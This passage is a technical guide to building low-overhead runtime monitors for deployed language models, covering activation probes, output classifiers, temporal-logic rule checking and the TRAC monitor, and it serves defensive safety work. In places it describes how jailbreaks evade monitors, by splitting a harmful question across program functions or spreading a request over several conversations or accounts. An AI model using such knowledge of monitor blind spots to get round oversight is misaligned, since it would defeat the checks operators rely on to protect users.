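# How to design low-overhead runtime monitors for deployed language models

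## What a runtime monitor sees and what it costs

A runtime monitor for a language model is a program that checks each conversation as it happens and can stop or change a reply that is turning harmful. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with chemical or biological weapons, but users keep finding jailbreaks, ways of phrasing a request that get around this training. Operators therefore use monitors as well. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that its first generation of monitors cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. These monitors also raised the cost of running the model by almost a quarter and made it refuse more harmless requests. The second generation was largely an effort to provide the same protection at a lower cost.

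### How a model produces a reply

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. During decoding, it generates the rest one at a time. Each new token goes back through the model to produce the next, as Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*. Decoding stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end. Engineers therefore measure both the time to first token, which includes any queueing, and the time per output token after that.

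Each generation step is a pass through all the model's layers. (*From Tokens to Layers* (2025) notes that diffusion models are an exception because they do not generate text token by token.) Each layer computes a vector for each token, and these vectors, called activations, are the input to the next layer. Ordinarily they are, in Anthropic's words, "used, then discarded". A monitor that reads them avoids running a second model over the same text.

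A deployed model's activations are hard to read because serving software merges operations and reuses memory to gain speed, and some intermediate results never reach the chip's main memory. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for copying internal states out of a running model. Copying from most of the points they tapped left the model's output bit-for-bit identical. However, they could not access the attention scores, which govern how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, without rewriting the fast routines that compute them.

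### An invented service

The worked examples all use the same hypothetical service. It handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. An exchange is a user's prompt and the model's reply. Each reply has 500 tokens and the model spends 20 milliseconds on each token, so a reply takes 10 seconds. About 12 exchanges therefore begin every second, about 116 replies are in progress at any moment, and the model writes 500 million reply tokens a day.

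The speed is realistic. MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind the MLPerf speed benchmarks, allows 15 milliseconds a token in its interactive test of the DeepSeek-R1 model and 80 in its server test. *ADTGuard* (2026), a study of a monitor that works during generation, measured 19.3 seconds for a request with a 1,024-token reply in its unmonitored baseline, or just under 19 milliseconds a token. The volume is small compared with that of the largest services. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic at 2,500 times as much.

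A 500-token reply is long. In a public trace of conversations on Microsoft's Azure cloud from 2024, which Agrawal and colleagues summarise, the median reply had 41 tokens, and only 1% exceeded 694. At 20 milliseconds a token, a 41-token reply is over in 0.8 seconds, so a monitor that catches harm midway through a 500-token reply may be too slow for a typical one. The figure of 100 harmful exchanges is an assumption. Real services will differ, perhaps by a lot, and the false-alarm calculation is sensitive to this number.

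### Where a monitor can read, and when

A monitor can read the prompt, the activations or the text of the reply. The table shows when each signal first becomes available in the hypothetical service, assuming the service sends each token to the user as soon as the model chooses it. The batch size of 50 tokens is an example.

| What the monitor reads | When it exists | Relative to what the user sees |
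|---|---|---|
| Prompt | On arrival | Before any of the reply |
| Activations over the prompt | End of prefill | Before any of the reply |
| Activations over a reply token | One step after the model chooses the token | 20 ms after the token |
| Text of the reply, in batches of 50 tokens | When the batch is full | Up to 0.98 s after the token, plus the monitor's own running time |

Intervening at the prompt adds the least delay, because the user is already waiting for the first token. A separate classifier adds no delay if it runs alongside the prefill and finishes first. But a harmful request can be hard to detect from the prompt alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who split a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it. Many of these attacks became detectable only after the model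 had begun to answer.

A model computes the activations it uses to pick token 200 just before it produces that token, so a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) may detect where a reply is heading. Activations that take token 200 itself into account come one step later, when the model processes that token to choose token 201.

An output monitor reads the text, and since it is usually a language model too, operators tend to feed it several tokens at a time. Cunningham and colleagues' monitor assesses the prompt first and then the reply in batches, including the prompt each time. Tokens can also arrive in bursts rather than at a steady rate, because some services use speculative decoding, in which a model that needs less compute drafts several tokens for the main model to check together.

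The invented service sends tokens faster than a user reads them. It writes 50 tokens a second, while Agrawal and colleagues give about 6 a second as a typical reading speed. When a reply ends after 10 seconds, the service has sent 500 tokens and a person reading along has reached about token 60. A late verdict can therefore still arrive in time for someone reading on a screen, but not for a user who saves the stream to a file. A monitor meant to withhold information from determined people therefore cannot rely on slow reading. The operator can instead keep a hold-back buffer of tokens that the user gets only after the monitor has passed them.

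### Traces, properties and verdicts

Runtime verification is a branch of computer science that Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes as the study of how to watch a running system and either raise an alarm or confirm that its behaviour meets a specification. The field calls each observation of the system an event, and the sequence of events so far a trace. A property is the set of acceptable traces.

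*Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, uses the example of a traffic light that must never turn yellow directly after red. The trace green, yellow, red does not violate this property. If yellow comes next, the trace violates it, and no later change of light can undo the violation.

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as something that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. Two verdicts, "satisfied" and "violated", are not enough. If a traffic light has followed a rule so far, for example, "satisfied" would be premature because the next event might break the rule. Leucker and Schallhart therefore add a third verdict for traces that are still undecided. Some properties do allow early approval. If the rule is that nothing bad may happen before a start-up routine has run, the monitor can report "satisfied"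 once the routine has run without incident.

For a language model, the events are the prompt and then the output tokens, sometimes along with the model's activations. After 200 tokens, the monitor has only a prefix of the reply, which could still continue in many ways. The complete trace will exist a few seconds later, but by then the user may already have the full reply.

Classical monitors are generated automatically from a formal specification, and their verdicts are final. A learned classifier produces a score, such as 0.93. This fits Leucker and Schallhart's definition, which allows a verdict to be a probability that the property holds, but the classifier lacks the classical assurance about when a verdict comes. Leucker and Schallhart require a monitor to stay undecided while the trace could still satisfy or violate the property, and to decide as soon as every possible continuation leads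 to the same verdict. A monitor that meets the first requirement is sound, meaning it never gives a wrong verdict. For many properties, even a classical monitor cannot be complete, meaning it cannot reach a verdict on every trace. For example, a monitor checking a traffic light stays undecided for as long as the light works correctly.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) applies runtime verification to language models and treats the model as opaque, so a monitor can supervise only the outputs and perhaps a few signals such as probabilities. This is right for a company that rents a model over the internet, but an operator that runs the model on its own machines can also read its activations. Reading activations is a form of instrumentation, which is what Bartocci and colleagues call the mechanism that carries events from a system to its monitor. They note that instrumentation can expose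 behaviour nobody could observe before.

"Monitorability" has different meanings in runtime verification and AI research. In runtime verification, it applies to properties. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, call a property monitorable after a given trace if, in essence, a monitor might still report a violation or a satisfaction. AI researchers now apply the word to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, as in the title of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) ask whether a monitor can use this reasoning to tell that a model is taking dangerous actions. They score how easily a person can follow the reasoning and how much of the necessary reasoning is there.

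Where a model produces chain-of-thought text, an output monitor can read it before the answer begins. However, this text may become less useful for monitoring over time. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in this kind of monitorability in its GPT-6 Astra model, and that Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models. From here on, "monitorability" has its older sense.

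### Computing, delay and refusals

Overhead is the extra computing or time that monitoring adds, as a share of the unmonitored service. Bauer and colleagues say a monitor should have little effect on the system's response time and memory use and, ideally, should not change its behaviour. A monitor that blocks replies changes behaviour on purpose, and when it blocks the wrong one, a user with a legitimate request goes unanswered. "Low overhead" can therefore mean little extra computing, little delay or few mistaken refusals, and a design that improves one of these may worsen another.

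A monitor's computing overhead includes both its arithmetic and the movement of data. A probe does very little arithmetic, but copying the data can add noticeable overhead. Yu and colleagues measured an average slowdown of about 6% in live serving with their general-purpose tool, whereas *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports no measurable delay from capturing a single layer for one request at a time. The difference in the amount of data copied probably explains much of the gap.

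Delay depends mainly on whether the system waits for the monitor. In synchronous monitoring, as Bartocci and colleagues define it, the system pauses at every event until the monitor has processed it. In asynchronous monitoring the system keeps running, which disturbs it less but lets some violations through before the alarm. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) timed two arrangements on harmless requests. Checking the input in parallel with the reply raised the median response time by 17%, and reviewing the finished draft raised it by 48%. A monitor's delay can be unrelated to how much computing it uses. A large classifier on separate machines may use a great deal of computing without making anyone wait, while a hold-back buffer delays users but needs hardly any computing.

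Evaluating refusals requires two rates. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of harmful exchanges that it flags. Suppose a monitor in the invented service has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%. Each day it flags 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 8% of these 1,090 flags are correct, even though the monitor correctly passes 99.9% of harmless exchanges. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

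A first monitor can pass whatever it flags to a better monitor instead of triggering a refusal, and much of the low overhead of recent designs comes from this.

Neither rate is easy to measure in live traffic because the exchanges are unlabelled, so operators report the share they refuse instead. Cunningham and colleagues' production system refused 0.05%, which would be 500 exchanges a day in the invented service. If 90 of those were harmful, the false positive rate would be 0.041%, so the refusal rate overstates it somewhat. Recall is harder to measure because the harmful exchanges a monitor misses are not flagged, so it has to be estimated from test cases with known answers.

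### The order of the decisions

A designer takes the decisions roughly in this order, because each depends on the ones before it.

1. State the policy so that a monitor can decide it from part of an exchange.
2. Pick out the rules that span several steps, which need a monitor with a memory.
3. Build the activation monitor: choose the layers to read and a way to turn many token scores into one.
4. Build the output monitor, and settle how large it is and whether it reads the prompt as well as the reply.
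5. Combine the two, for example by letting the cheap one screen everything and call in the other.
6. Set the thresholds, which fix the false positive rate and the recall.
7. Add up the computing and compare it with the budget. An overrun sends the designer back to step 5.
8. Decide how many tokens to hold back and what the user gets when the monitor stops a reply.
9. Test the whole arrangement before launch, including against people who are trying to beat it, and go on testing afterwards.

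## Writing the policy as a property a monitor can decide

A policy usually starts as a sentence, such as "the assistant must never reveal a customer's account number". Before anyone builds a monitor for it, the operator has to decide what counts as an event and which traces are acceptable. The policy's wording can determine whether a monitor can catch every violation, some of them or none. The examples below concern a bank's chat assistant and assume for now that events are labeled correctly, for instance as containing an account number or a warning.

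### Safety properties and their duals

A safety property forbids some bad event. More exactly, every trace that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. "Never reveal an account number" is a safety property because once a reply reveals the number, nothing later in the reply can undo the disclosure.

The dual of a safety property is a co-safety property, also called a guarantee property. Every trace that satisfies a co-safety property, such as "eventually give a warning", has a finite prefix whose every continuation also satisfies it. A property is co-safety exactly when its complement, the set of all other traces, is a safety property. *Monitorability for Runtime Verification* (2023) notes that runtime verification commonly concentrates on safety properties because a monitor can always detect their violation in finite time.

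A rule against harmful content is a safety property only if every violation becomes irreversible at some point in the reply. A rule that forbids instructions for making a nerve agent, whatever the reply goes on to add, meets this condition. Suppose instead that the rule is that a reply must not leave the reader with a false belief about a medicine. A reply might state a common myth and then correct it, so a prefix that ends just after the myth is not yet a violation. The drafter therefore has to find the point at which the harm becomes irreversible.

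A policy can sometimes define a violation as occurring before the prohibited output is complete. For example, a model writes a ten-digit account number over several tokens. If the policy defines a leak as the complete number, the user already has most of the digits when the monitor reports the violation. The operator may prefer to define a leak as the first few digits that match a real account.

### Temporal logic with three verdicts

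Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard notation for properties of traces. Its formulas combine statements about single events, such as "leak" or "warning", using "and", "or", "not", an arrow for "if … then", and operators for time.

| Formula | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p holds at the next event |
| F p | finally | p holds now or at some later event |
| G p | globally | p holds now and at every later event |
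| p U q | until | q holds now or later, and p holds at every event before that |

In this notation, "never reveal an account number" is G(not leak), and "eventually give a warning" is F warning. "Until" (U) is enough to define both F and G, since F p is short for (true U p), and G p is short for not F(not p).

LTL was designed for infinite traces. Bauer and colleagues adapted it to prefixes by giving its formulas three values, which match the verdicts "satisfied", "violated" and "undecided". A formula is true on a prefix if every infinite continuation satisfies it (a good prefix), false if none does (a bad prefix), and inconclusive otherwise. A prefix is ugly if no finite continuation can turn it into a good or bad one.

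The verdict on a policy does not always follow from the verdicts on its individual rules. Suppose one team at the bank requires the assistant to read the account number back for confirmation, F leak, while another team forbids revealing it, G(not leak). Before the conversation starts, the verdict on each rule is inconclusive, but the verdict on the two together is already false because no conversation can satisfy both. A system that runs one monitor per rule and combines the verdicts will not report the conflict until the number appears. Its verdicts are correct but can come late, so it helps to check the rules for contradictions before launch.

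Bauer and colleagues concluded from similar cases that the three-valued logic could not have an inductive semantics, which builds the meaning of a formula from the meanings of its parts. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) shows that this holds only if the meaning of a formula is a truth value. The paper instead assigns each formula the set of traces that settle it as true and the set that settle it as false, and both sets can be built from those of the formula's parts.

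### Sound and complete monitors

Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, make two assumptions about monitors. Every verdict rests on a finite prefix, and every verdict is final, so a monitor that accepts or rejects a prefix gives the same verdict on all its continuations. In their terms too, a sound monitor never gives a wrong verdict. They divide completeness into two guarantees:

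- A violation-complete monitor rejects every trace that violates the property.
- A satisfaction-complete monitor accepts every trace that satisfies the property.

A complete monitor offers both. For an operator who wants to stop violations, soundness means no false alarms and violation-completeness means no misses. In static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, "sound" often means that a tool finds every error of the kind it covers, though it may also raise false alarms. In runtime verification, that tool would be called violation-complete and possibly unsound. Readers who see a detector described as "sound" should therefore check which meaning the writer intends.

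These guarantees assume that events are labelled correctly. A short program can recognise an account number by its format, but recognising a warning probably requires a learned classifier. If the classifier wrongly labels an event as a leak, the monitor will stop a harmless reply even if its logic is correct. Learned detectors therefore need measured error rates instead of a proof of soundness.

Even with perfect labels, almost no property has a monitor that is both sound and complete. Aceto and colleagues prove this for traces that may be finite or infinite. They suppose that a property P has such a monitor and consider the empty trace, in which nothing has happened yet.

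1. Suppose the empty trace satisfies P. The monitor is complete, so it accepts the empty trace.
2. Verdicts are final, so the monitor also accepts every continuation of the empty trace. Every trace is such a continuation.
3. The monitor is sound, so every trace satisfies P.

If the empty trace violates P, the same reasoning with "rejects" in place of "accepts" shows that no trace satisfies P. So the only properties with a sound and complete monitor are those that permit every trace or no trace (Aceto and colleagues, Proposition 1).

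The proof relies on treating the empty trace as a possible complete execution. If every execution runs forever, another event always comes, and a monitor can wait for it. A rule such as "the first message contains a greeting" then has a sound and complete monitor, because one event settles it. *Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) identifies exactly which properties of infinite traces have such monitors in the logic it studies. Amjad and colleagues prove, also for infinite traces, that these are the properties that are both safety and co-safety. But a customer can close the browser at any moment, so Proposition 1 is the better guide for a monitor that cannot observe the end of an execution.

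### Weaker guarantees

Aceto and colleagues keep soundness and relax completeness in steps. The fewer guarantees an operator demands, the more policies qualify.

| Guarantee | What a sound monitor can do | Example policy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Reach a verdict on every trace | Only "anything goes" and "nothing is allowed" |
| Violation-complete | Reject every violating trace | Never reveal an account number |
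| Satisfaction-complete | Accept every satisfying trace | Eventually give a warning |
| Persistently informative | Reach a verdict on some continuation of every prefix | Never reveal an account number, and eventually give a warning |
| Informative | Reach a verdict on at least one trace | The customer accepts the terms in the first message, or every request eventually gets an answer |
| Merely sound | Avoid wrong verdicts, perhaps by never giving one | Every request eventually gets an answer |

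The violation-complete row covers exactly the safety properties, and the satisfaction-complete row covers exactly the co-safety properties. A monitor for "never reveal an account number" rejects the trace as soon as an event reveals one, but it cannot accept before the end because the next event might be a leak. A monitor for "eventually give a warning" accepts when the warning appears, but it cannot reject before the end because a warning might still come.

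Joining the two rules gives G(not leak) and F warning, which is neither a safety nor a co-safety property. A conversation that goes on forever with no leak and no warning violates the joint policy, but no finite prefix proves the violation, so no sound monitor can be violation-complete. A conversation with a warning and no leak satisfies the policy, but a leak could follow any prefix, so no sound monitor can accept it. The policy is still persistently informative because a leak at any point would prove a violation.

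A monitor for this joint policy catches every leak but no missing warnings, so it catches exactly what a monitor for leaks alone would. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, prove more generally that every property has a smallest safety property containing it, and that a monitor for that safety property can report exactly the same violations as a monitor for the original. Here the smallest safety property is "never reveal an account number". The operator can therefore run the simpler monitor without missing any violation the joint monitor would catch, and deal with the warning separately.

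Many policies combine several "never" and "eventually" rules. Amjad and colleagues prove that any finite combination of safety and co-safety properties using "and" and "or" is persistently informative. For a policy "A and B", every prefix has some continuation that settles A. If that continuation violates A, it also violates the policy. If it satisfies A, some further continuation settles B and therefore the policy.

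Policies that are only informative do not combine so well. In the table's example, a customer who accepts the terms in the first message satisfies the policy at once. Otherwise, no later event can produce a verdict. A second policy might require that either the customer does not accept the terms in the first message or every request eventually gets an answer. This policy is also informative, but the two together are equivalent to "every request eventually gets an answer", which no monitor can decide.

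Ciccone and colleagues describe a monitor that also reports when it can no longer reach a verdict. In the example, the operator could switch this monitor off after the first message and save the computation it would have used on the rest of the conversation.

Definitions in this field are easy to get wrong. Aceto and colleagues found that a definition of monitorability, published in the belief that it covered only safety and co-safety properties, also admits the property "the trace is finite", which is neither. Amjad and colleagues reduced this risk by checking all their definitions and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a proof. Their classification closely resembles the table above but covers only infinite traces. They conjecture that allowing finite traces generally makes the classes smaller, but leave the details open.

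### Adding a deadline

In LTL, "every request eventually gets an answer" is G(request → F answer). No prefix of a trace decides this rule, because any prefix can continue in a way that satisfies it or in a way that violates it. The trace satisfies the rule if every later event is an answer, and violates it if every later event is a request with no answer. A monitor's verdict is therefore always "undecided", and Amjad and colleagues write that "no run-time monitor will ever be useful for this property". For example, an assistant that has ignored 50 requests in a row has not yet broken the rule, since it might answer them all in the next turn.

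A deadline solves the problem. Let each event be a turn, consisting of a customer's message and the assistant's reply, and require an answer within three turns, counting the turn in which the request arrives:

G(request → (answer or X answer or X X answer))

The monitor only has to count turns since the oldest open request. If a request arrives in turn 4 and turns 4, 5 and 6 contain no answer, the monitor reports a violation at the end of turn 6. Every violation now appears in a finite prefix, so the monitor can be violation-complete. It still cannot accept early, because a later request might go unanswered. The formula lets a single answer close all open requests, so an operator who wants a separate answer to each request needs a more detailed rule.

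The customer in this example might leave after turn 5. Whether this breaks the rule depends on the meaning of "next" at the end of a trace. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, distinguish a strong next, which is false if no further event exists, from a weak next, which is true in that case. With the strong next, the short conversation is a violation even though one more turn could have brought the answer, so the rule is no longer a safety property over finite and infinite traces. With the weak next, leaving early is acceptable and the rule remains a safety property. The weak next suits a bank that wants to catch an assistant ignoring its customers.

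Deadlines can also use clock time. In *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) show that, for infinite runs in which time keeps advancing, "every request is eventually followed by a grant" has no violation-complete or satisfaction-complete monitor, but has a violation-complete one once the grant has a deadline. A plain "eventually" rule with a deadline can have a complete monitor, which accepts when the event occurs and rejects when the time runs out. In the invented service, a monitor reaches a verdict on "give a warning within the first 100 tokens" within 2 seconds, provided the reply is at least 100 tokens long.

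Amara and colleagues also offer a test that a drafter can apply directly to a formula. It works in metric temporal logic, which is LTL with time limits on its operators:

1. Rewrite the formula so that "until" and "next" are its only time operators.
2. Ignore every "next" and every "until" that has a finite time limit.
3. For each remaining "until", count how many times "not" applies to it.

A violation-complete monitor exists if all the counts are odd, and a satisfaction-complete one exists if they are all even. If no "until" remains, both guarantees are available. If some counts are odd and others even, they don't determine whether either kind of monitor exists.

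"Never reveal an account number" becomes not(true U leak), with a count of one, so it passes for violations. "Eventually give a warning" becomes (true U warning), with a count of zero, so it passes for satisfactions. The request rule becomes

not(true U (request and not(true U answer)))

The test is inconclusive because the outer "until" has a count of one and the inner "until" has a count of two. Adding a deadline to the answer removes the inner "until" from the count, and the rule then passes the test for violations.

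The deadline also affects how much memory the monitor needs. A fixed amount is enough if the window opens at the moment of the request, as in "within 30 seconds". Amara and colleagues note that a fixed amount is not always enough for windows that open later, such as "between 10 and 30 seconds after the request".

Adding a deadline makes the policy decidable but also changes it. The rule about medical myths could become "correct any myth within 50 tokens", which the invented service generates in 1 second. A reply that corrects the myth after 60 tokens would then violate the policy, even though its reader ends up well informed. A longer deadline permits more good replies but delays the verdict, and it requires a larger hold-back buffer if the operator wants to keep uncorrected myths from users.

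### What the end of a reply settles

The theory so far assumes that the monitor cannot detect whether a trace has ended. With a language model, however, the monitor can treat the token that ends a reply as an event. Aceto and colleagues point out that every property becomes monitorable if the end of a finite trace is observable, because no continuation is left to consider. Proposition 1 also no longer applies, because its proof requires a verdict on the empty trace, and a monitor that can observe the end has to give a verdict only on finished replies.

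For rules about a single reply, the end event therefore settles any verdict that was still undecided. A reply that ends without a warning violates "eventually give a warning", and one that ends without a leak satisfies "never reveal an account number". But by then the user has the whole reply, unless the service held some back. This may not matter for a missing warning, which the service can add at the end. A rule that a reply must be balanced as a whole is harder to enforce, because the operator has to either hold back the entire reply or accept that users will see some violations.

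Two rules can also give identical verdicts throughout a conversation and differ only at the end event. For example, "no account details until the customer passes the identity check" can be written as (not details) U check, where U ("until") requires the check to happen eventually. A more lenient version adds "or G(not details)", so that a conversation with no account details needs no check. During the conversation, monitors for both versions report a violation if details come before the check and satisfaction if the check comes first. At the end, only the strict version reports a violation if the customer just asked about opening hours and never took the check.

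The end of a conversation is less clear than the end of a reply, because a customer may come back a week later. An operator could declare a conversation over after 24 hours of silence. This would make "every request eventually gets an answer" decidable, but only after those 24 hours had passed.

A monitor can also give provisional verdicts. Bauer and colleagues split "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether the trace would satisfy the formula if it stopped at that point. The request rule is presumably false while a request is open and presumably true otherwise. Amjad and colleagues object that such verdicts can be arbitrary. Their example is a light that flashes on and off forever, with a rule that it must be on infinitely often. The light satisfies the rule, but the verdict is "presumably false" whenever observation stops while the light is off.

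A classifier's running score is provisional in the same way, because it may be high at token 200 and low again by token 300. A high score becomes final only if the operator stops the reply because of it.

### Harm spread over separate conversations

A monitor compares one trace at a time with a set of acceptable traces. If each trace is a single conversation, the monitor cannot allow two conversations individually and also forbid one user from having both. Suppose a user obtains one part of a dangerous procedure in conversation A and the rest in conversation B, and each conversation is acceptable by itself. If the set contains both, the monitor lets this user have both. Removing B from the set would block everyone who has conversation B, including people who never had conversation A.

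A rule about several executions together is a hyperproperty. In the framework of Ciccone and colleagues, a whole set of traces satisfies or violates a hyperproperty, and the monitor observes a finite set of prefixes.

An operator can turn the rule back into an ordinary property by joining all of an account's conversations into one trace. "Never give the same account every part of the procedure" is then a safety property, violated at the event that supplies the last missing part. The monitor has to store which parts each account has received, possibly for months. This approach also assumes that each account corresponds to one person. Someone who opens a second account splits the trace again, and people who share an account may trigger a violation that none of them intended.

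## Checking rules that span several steps

Suppose the bank's assistant can also move money, and the bank adds the rule "no transfer before the customer confirms". A classifier that scores each message separately cannot enforce this rule, because a transfer is allowed only if the customer has already confirmed it. The monitor therefore has to keep a record of earlier steps.

### Labelling events, then checking their order

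Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, divide the work between two components. A labeller reads the conversation and marks which statements from a fixed list are true at each step, such as "the customer confirms" or "the assistant makes a transfer". A formal monitor then checks the order of these labels without reading the text. The labeller can be a language model, a trained classifier or a short program. The labeller may need the whole conversation history, since "yes" is a confirmation only if the assistant has just asked for one.

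Agents, models that act by calling software tools, often need less labelling. *AgentLTL* (2026) defines its rules in terms of tool calls and takes the facts from the recorded call and its response. A call to the bank's payment function is a transfer by definition. The customer's confirmation is still free text, unless the app has a button for it. *MENTOR* (2026), another monitor for tool calls, uses a language model to label the parts in natural language.

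### Formula progression, one event at a time

Formula progression rewrites the rule after each event as a formula that the rest of the conversation must satisfy, given what has happened so far. If the formula becomes True, the verdict is "satisfied", and if it becomes False, the verdict is "violated". Otherwise the verdict stays undecided.

Let C stand for "no transfer until the customer confirms", in the lenient version that also accepts a conversation with no confirmation and no transfer:

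C = ((not transfer) U confirm) or G(not transfer)

After an event, C becomes

(confirm now) or ((no transfer now) and C)

The labels turn each "now" part into True or False:

- If the event has neither label, the result is False or (True and C), which simplifies to C.
- If the customer confirms, the result is True or (True and C), which simplifies to True.
- If the assistant makes a transfer, the result is False or (False and C), which simplifies to False.

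An event with both labels also gives True, even if the transfer came first, so the operator should treat each message and each tool call as a separate event.

After one confirmation, C becomes True and allows any number of later transfers. The bank can close this loophole with a longer rule, C and G(transfer → X C), which applies C again after every transfer.

| Event | Label | Formula left over | Verdict |
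|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer asks for the balance | None | C and G(transfer → X C) | Undecided |
| 2. Customer confirms a payment | confirm | G(transfer → X C) | Undecided |
| 3. Assistant sends the payment | transfer | C and G(transfer → X C) | Undecided |
| 4. Assistant sends it again | transfer | False | Violated |

### What each step costs

Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces* that one progression step takes time proportional to the formula's length but can double that length. In the worst case, the formula therefore grows exponentially with the number of events. In the bank's example, simplifying the formula after each event keeps it from exceeding its original length.

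Simplification also affects the verdict. Amjad and colleagues prove that progression gives the correct three-valued verdicts if the simplifier recognises every formula that is always true or always false. Such a simplifier can be slow, but a faster one that misses some cases delays some verdicts. For example, progression leaves the contradictory pair F leak and G(not leak) unchanged until a leak occurs. Winkler and colleagues avoid the delay by checking after each event whether any continuation could still satisfy the formula. These checks took 62% of their monitor's time on average.

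The usual alternative to progression is to compile the rule in advance into an automaton, a fixed set of states with a transition for each possible event. Each step is then a table lookup. The bank's longer rule needs only three states: awaiting confirmation, confirmed and violated. In an experiment with traces of 100 events, *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) found that an automaton-based monitor stayed roughly constant in size, while progressed formulas could grow.

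Compiling can fail when there are many rules. Winkler and colleagues tested both methods on 3,637 pairs of a rule set and a trace from business records, with a limit of 180 seconds each. Progression finished 3,535 pairs and the automata finished 2,621. In the runs that finished, the median time for a whole trace was 0.19 seconds with progression and 0.01 seconds with the faster automaton tool. A bank that applies a few fixed rules to every conversation can compile them once and use the automaton. Progression is more convenient if the rules change often, because the operator can add or remove a rule without recompiling. With either method, a language model used as the labeller will probably add far more overhead than the logic.

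### TRAC and the perfect labeller

Alamdari and colleagues built their monitor, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), on progression. It repeats these steps:

1. The model receives an input and produces an output.
2. The labeller reads the history and returns the statements that are now true.
3. The monitor progresses the formula.
4. If the formula has changed, the monitor adds the step to a witness, a record of the inputs, outputs, labels and remaining formulas that explain the verdict.
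5. The monitor reports the verdict and the witness.

In the bank's example, the witness contains events 2, 3 and 4. It omits the question about the balance, which left the formula unchanged.

The authors prove that TRAC is sound if the labeller is perfect, meaning that it assigns every relevant label and no incorrect ones.

Suppose the customer confirms at event 2 by writing "yep, do it", and the labeller misses the confirmation. The formula still requires one, so the proper transfer at event 3 turns the formula into False, and the monitor reports a violation that did not happen. False stays False under progression, so every later verdict in the conversation is also "violated".

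A variant called TRAC with reset limits the damage from a wrong verdict. After reporting a violation, it restores the original formula and clears the witness. The wrong verdict stands, but the monitor can check the next transfer afresh. The operator can also count violations and tolerate an occasional one. Resetting does not help with the opposite error, in which the labeller reports a confirmation that the customer never gave, because the monitor then misses the unauthorised transfer and reports no violation to trigger a reset.

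The variant also resets after a rule is satisfied. With the short rule C, a confirmation makes C True, the reset restores C, and the monitor then wrongly reports the confirmed transfer as a violation. The longer rule avoids this because it never becomes True. Anyone who writes rules for this variant has to check what each rule means after a reset.

### Language models as judges of order

A simpler design would give a language model the whole log and the rules in plain English, and ask it to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared such judges with TRAC with reset in three simulated environments:

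- In a delivery-planning task, an agent moved 20 packages by truck under 27 rules, such as "package 3 should be delivered before package 2".
- In a text-based cooking game, one of four rules allowed the agent to take the knife only if it cut something within the next four steps.
- In a simulated science laboratory, one of five rules required the agent to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

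The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, over 40 runs. TRAC with a language model as labeller scored highest in all three environments. Even with small labelling models, TRAC beat the largest models working alone as judges. Giving the judges examples and the correct labels for every step did not reliably help, which suggests they had trouble with the order of events as well as with recognising them.

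The comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because TRAC itself produced the reference answers from perfect labels. A judge could lose points for interpreting an English rule differently from the formula, for instance by disagreeing on what counts as a new violation after the first.

Labelling accuracy across six models, from the small Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 98% to 99% in the laboratory and 87% to 99% in the cooking game, but only 77% to 79% in the delivery task. Using a larger model made almost no difference in the delivery task. Even 99% accuracy may be too low for a busy service. If the bank handles 10,000 properly confirmed transfers a day and the labeller misses 1% of the confirmations, the monitor raises 100 false alarms a day.

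A second set of tests isolated reasoning about time. The researchers generated random events, such as "a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and asked models whether event A occurred and event B came later. They varied the gap between A and B from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps, and their accuracy fell nearly to chance, while the strongest models stayed accurate. On a more complex rule with 16 alternative sequences of events, the strongest models also became less accurate. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20, and as each step described more objects. Rewriting the rule in more precise English, or adding the formula, did not reliably help.

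The length of the gap does not affect progression. Once A has occurred, the remaining formula is F B, and it stays the same until B arrives. However, the traces in the gap test grew longer along with the gap, so the judges may have struggled partly because of trace length. They also had no tools. A judge that can write and run a short program could check the order mechanically, and models newer than those tested may do better even without tools.

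### Predicting a violation

A report that arrives after the money has gone is of limited use. TRAC's predictive version has the model generate several possible continuations, then labels each one and progresses the formula along it. The share of continuations that break a rule is the estimated risk. If this exceeds a threshold, the monitor intervenes in one of three ways:

- **Resampling:** the model generates five candidate outputs, and the monitor picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
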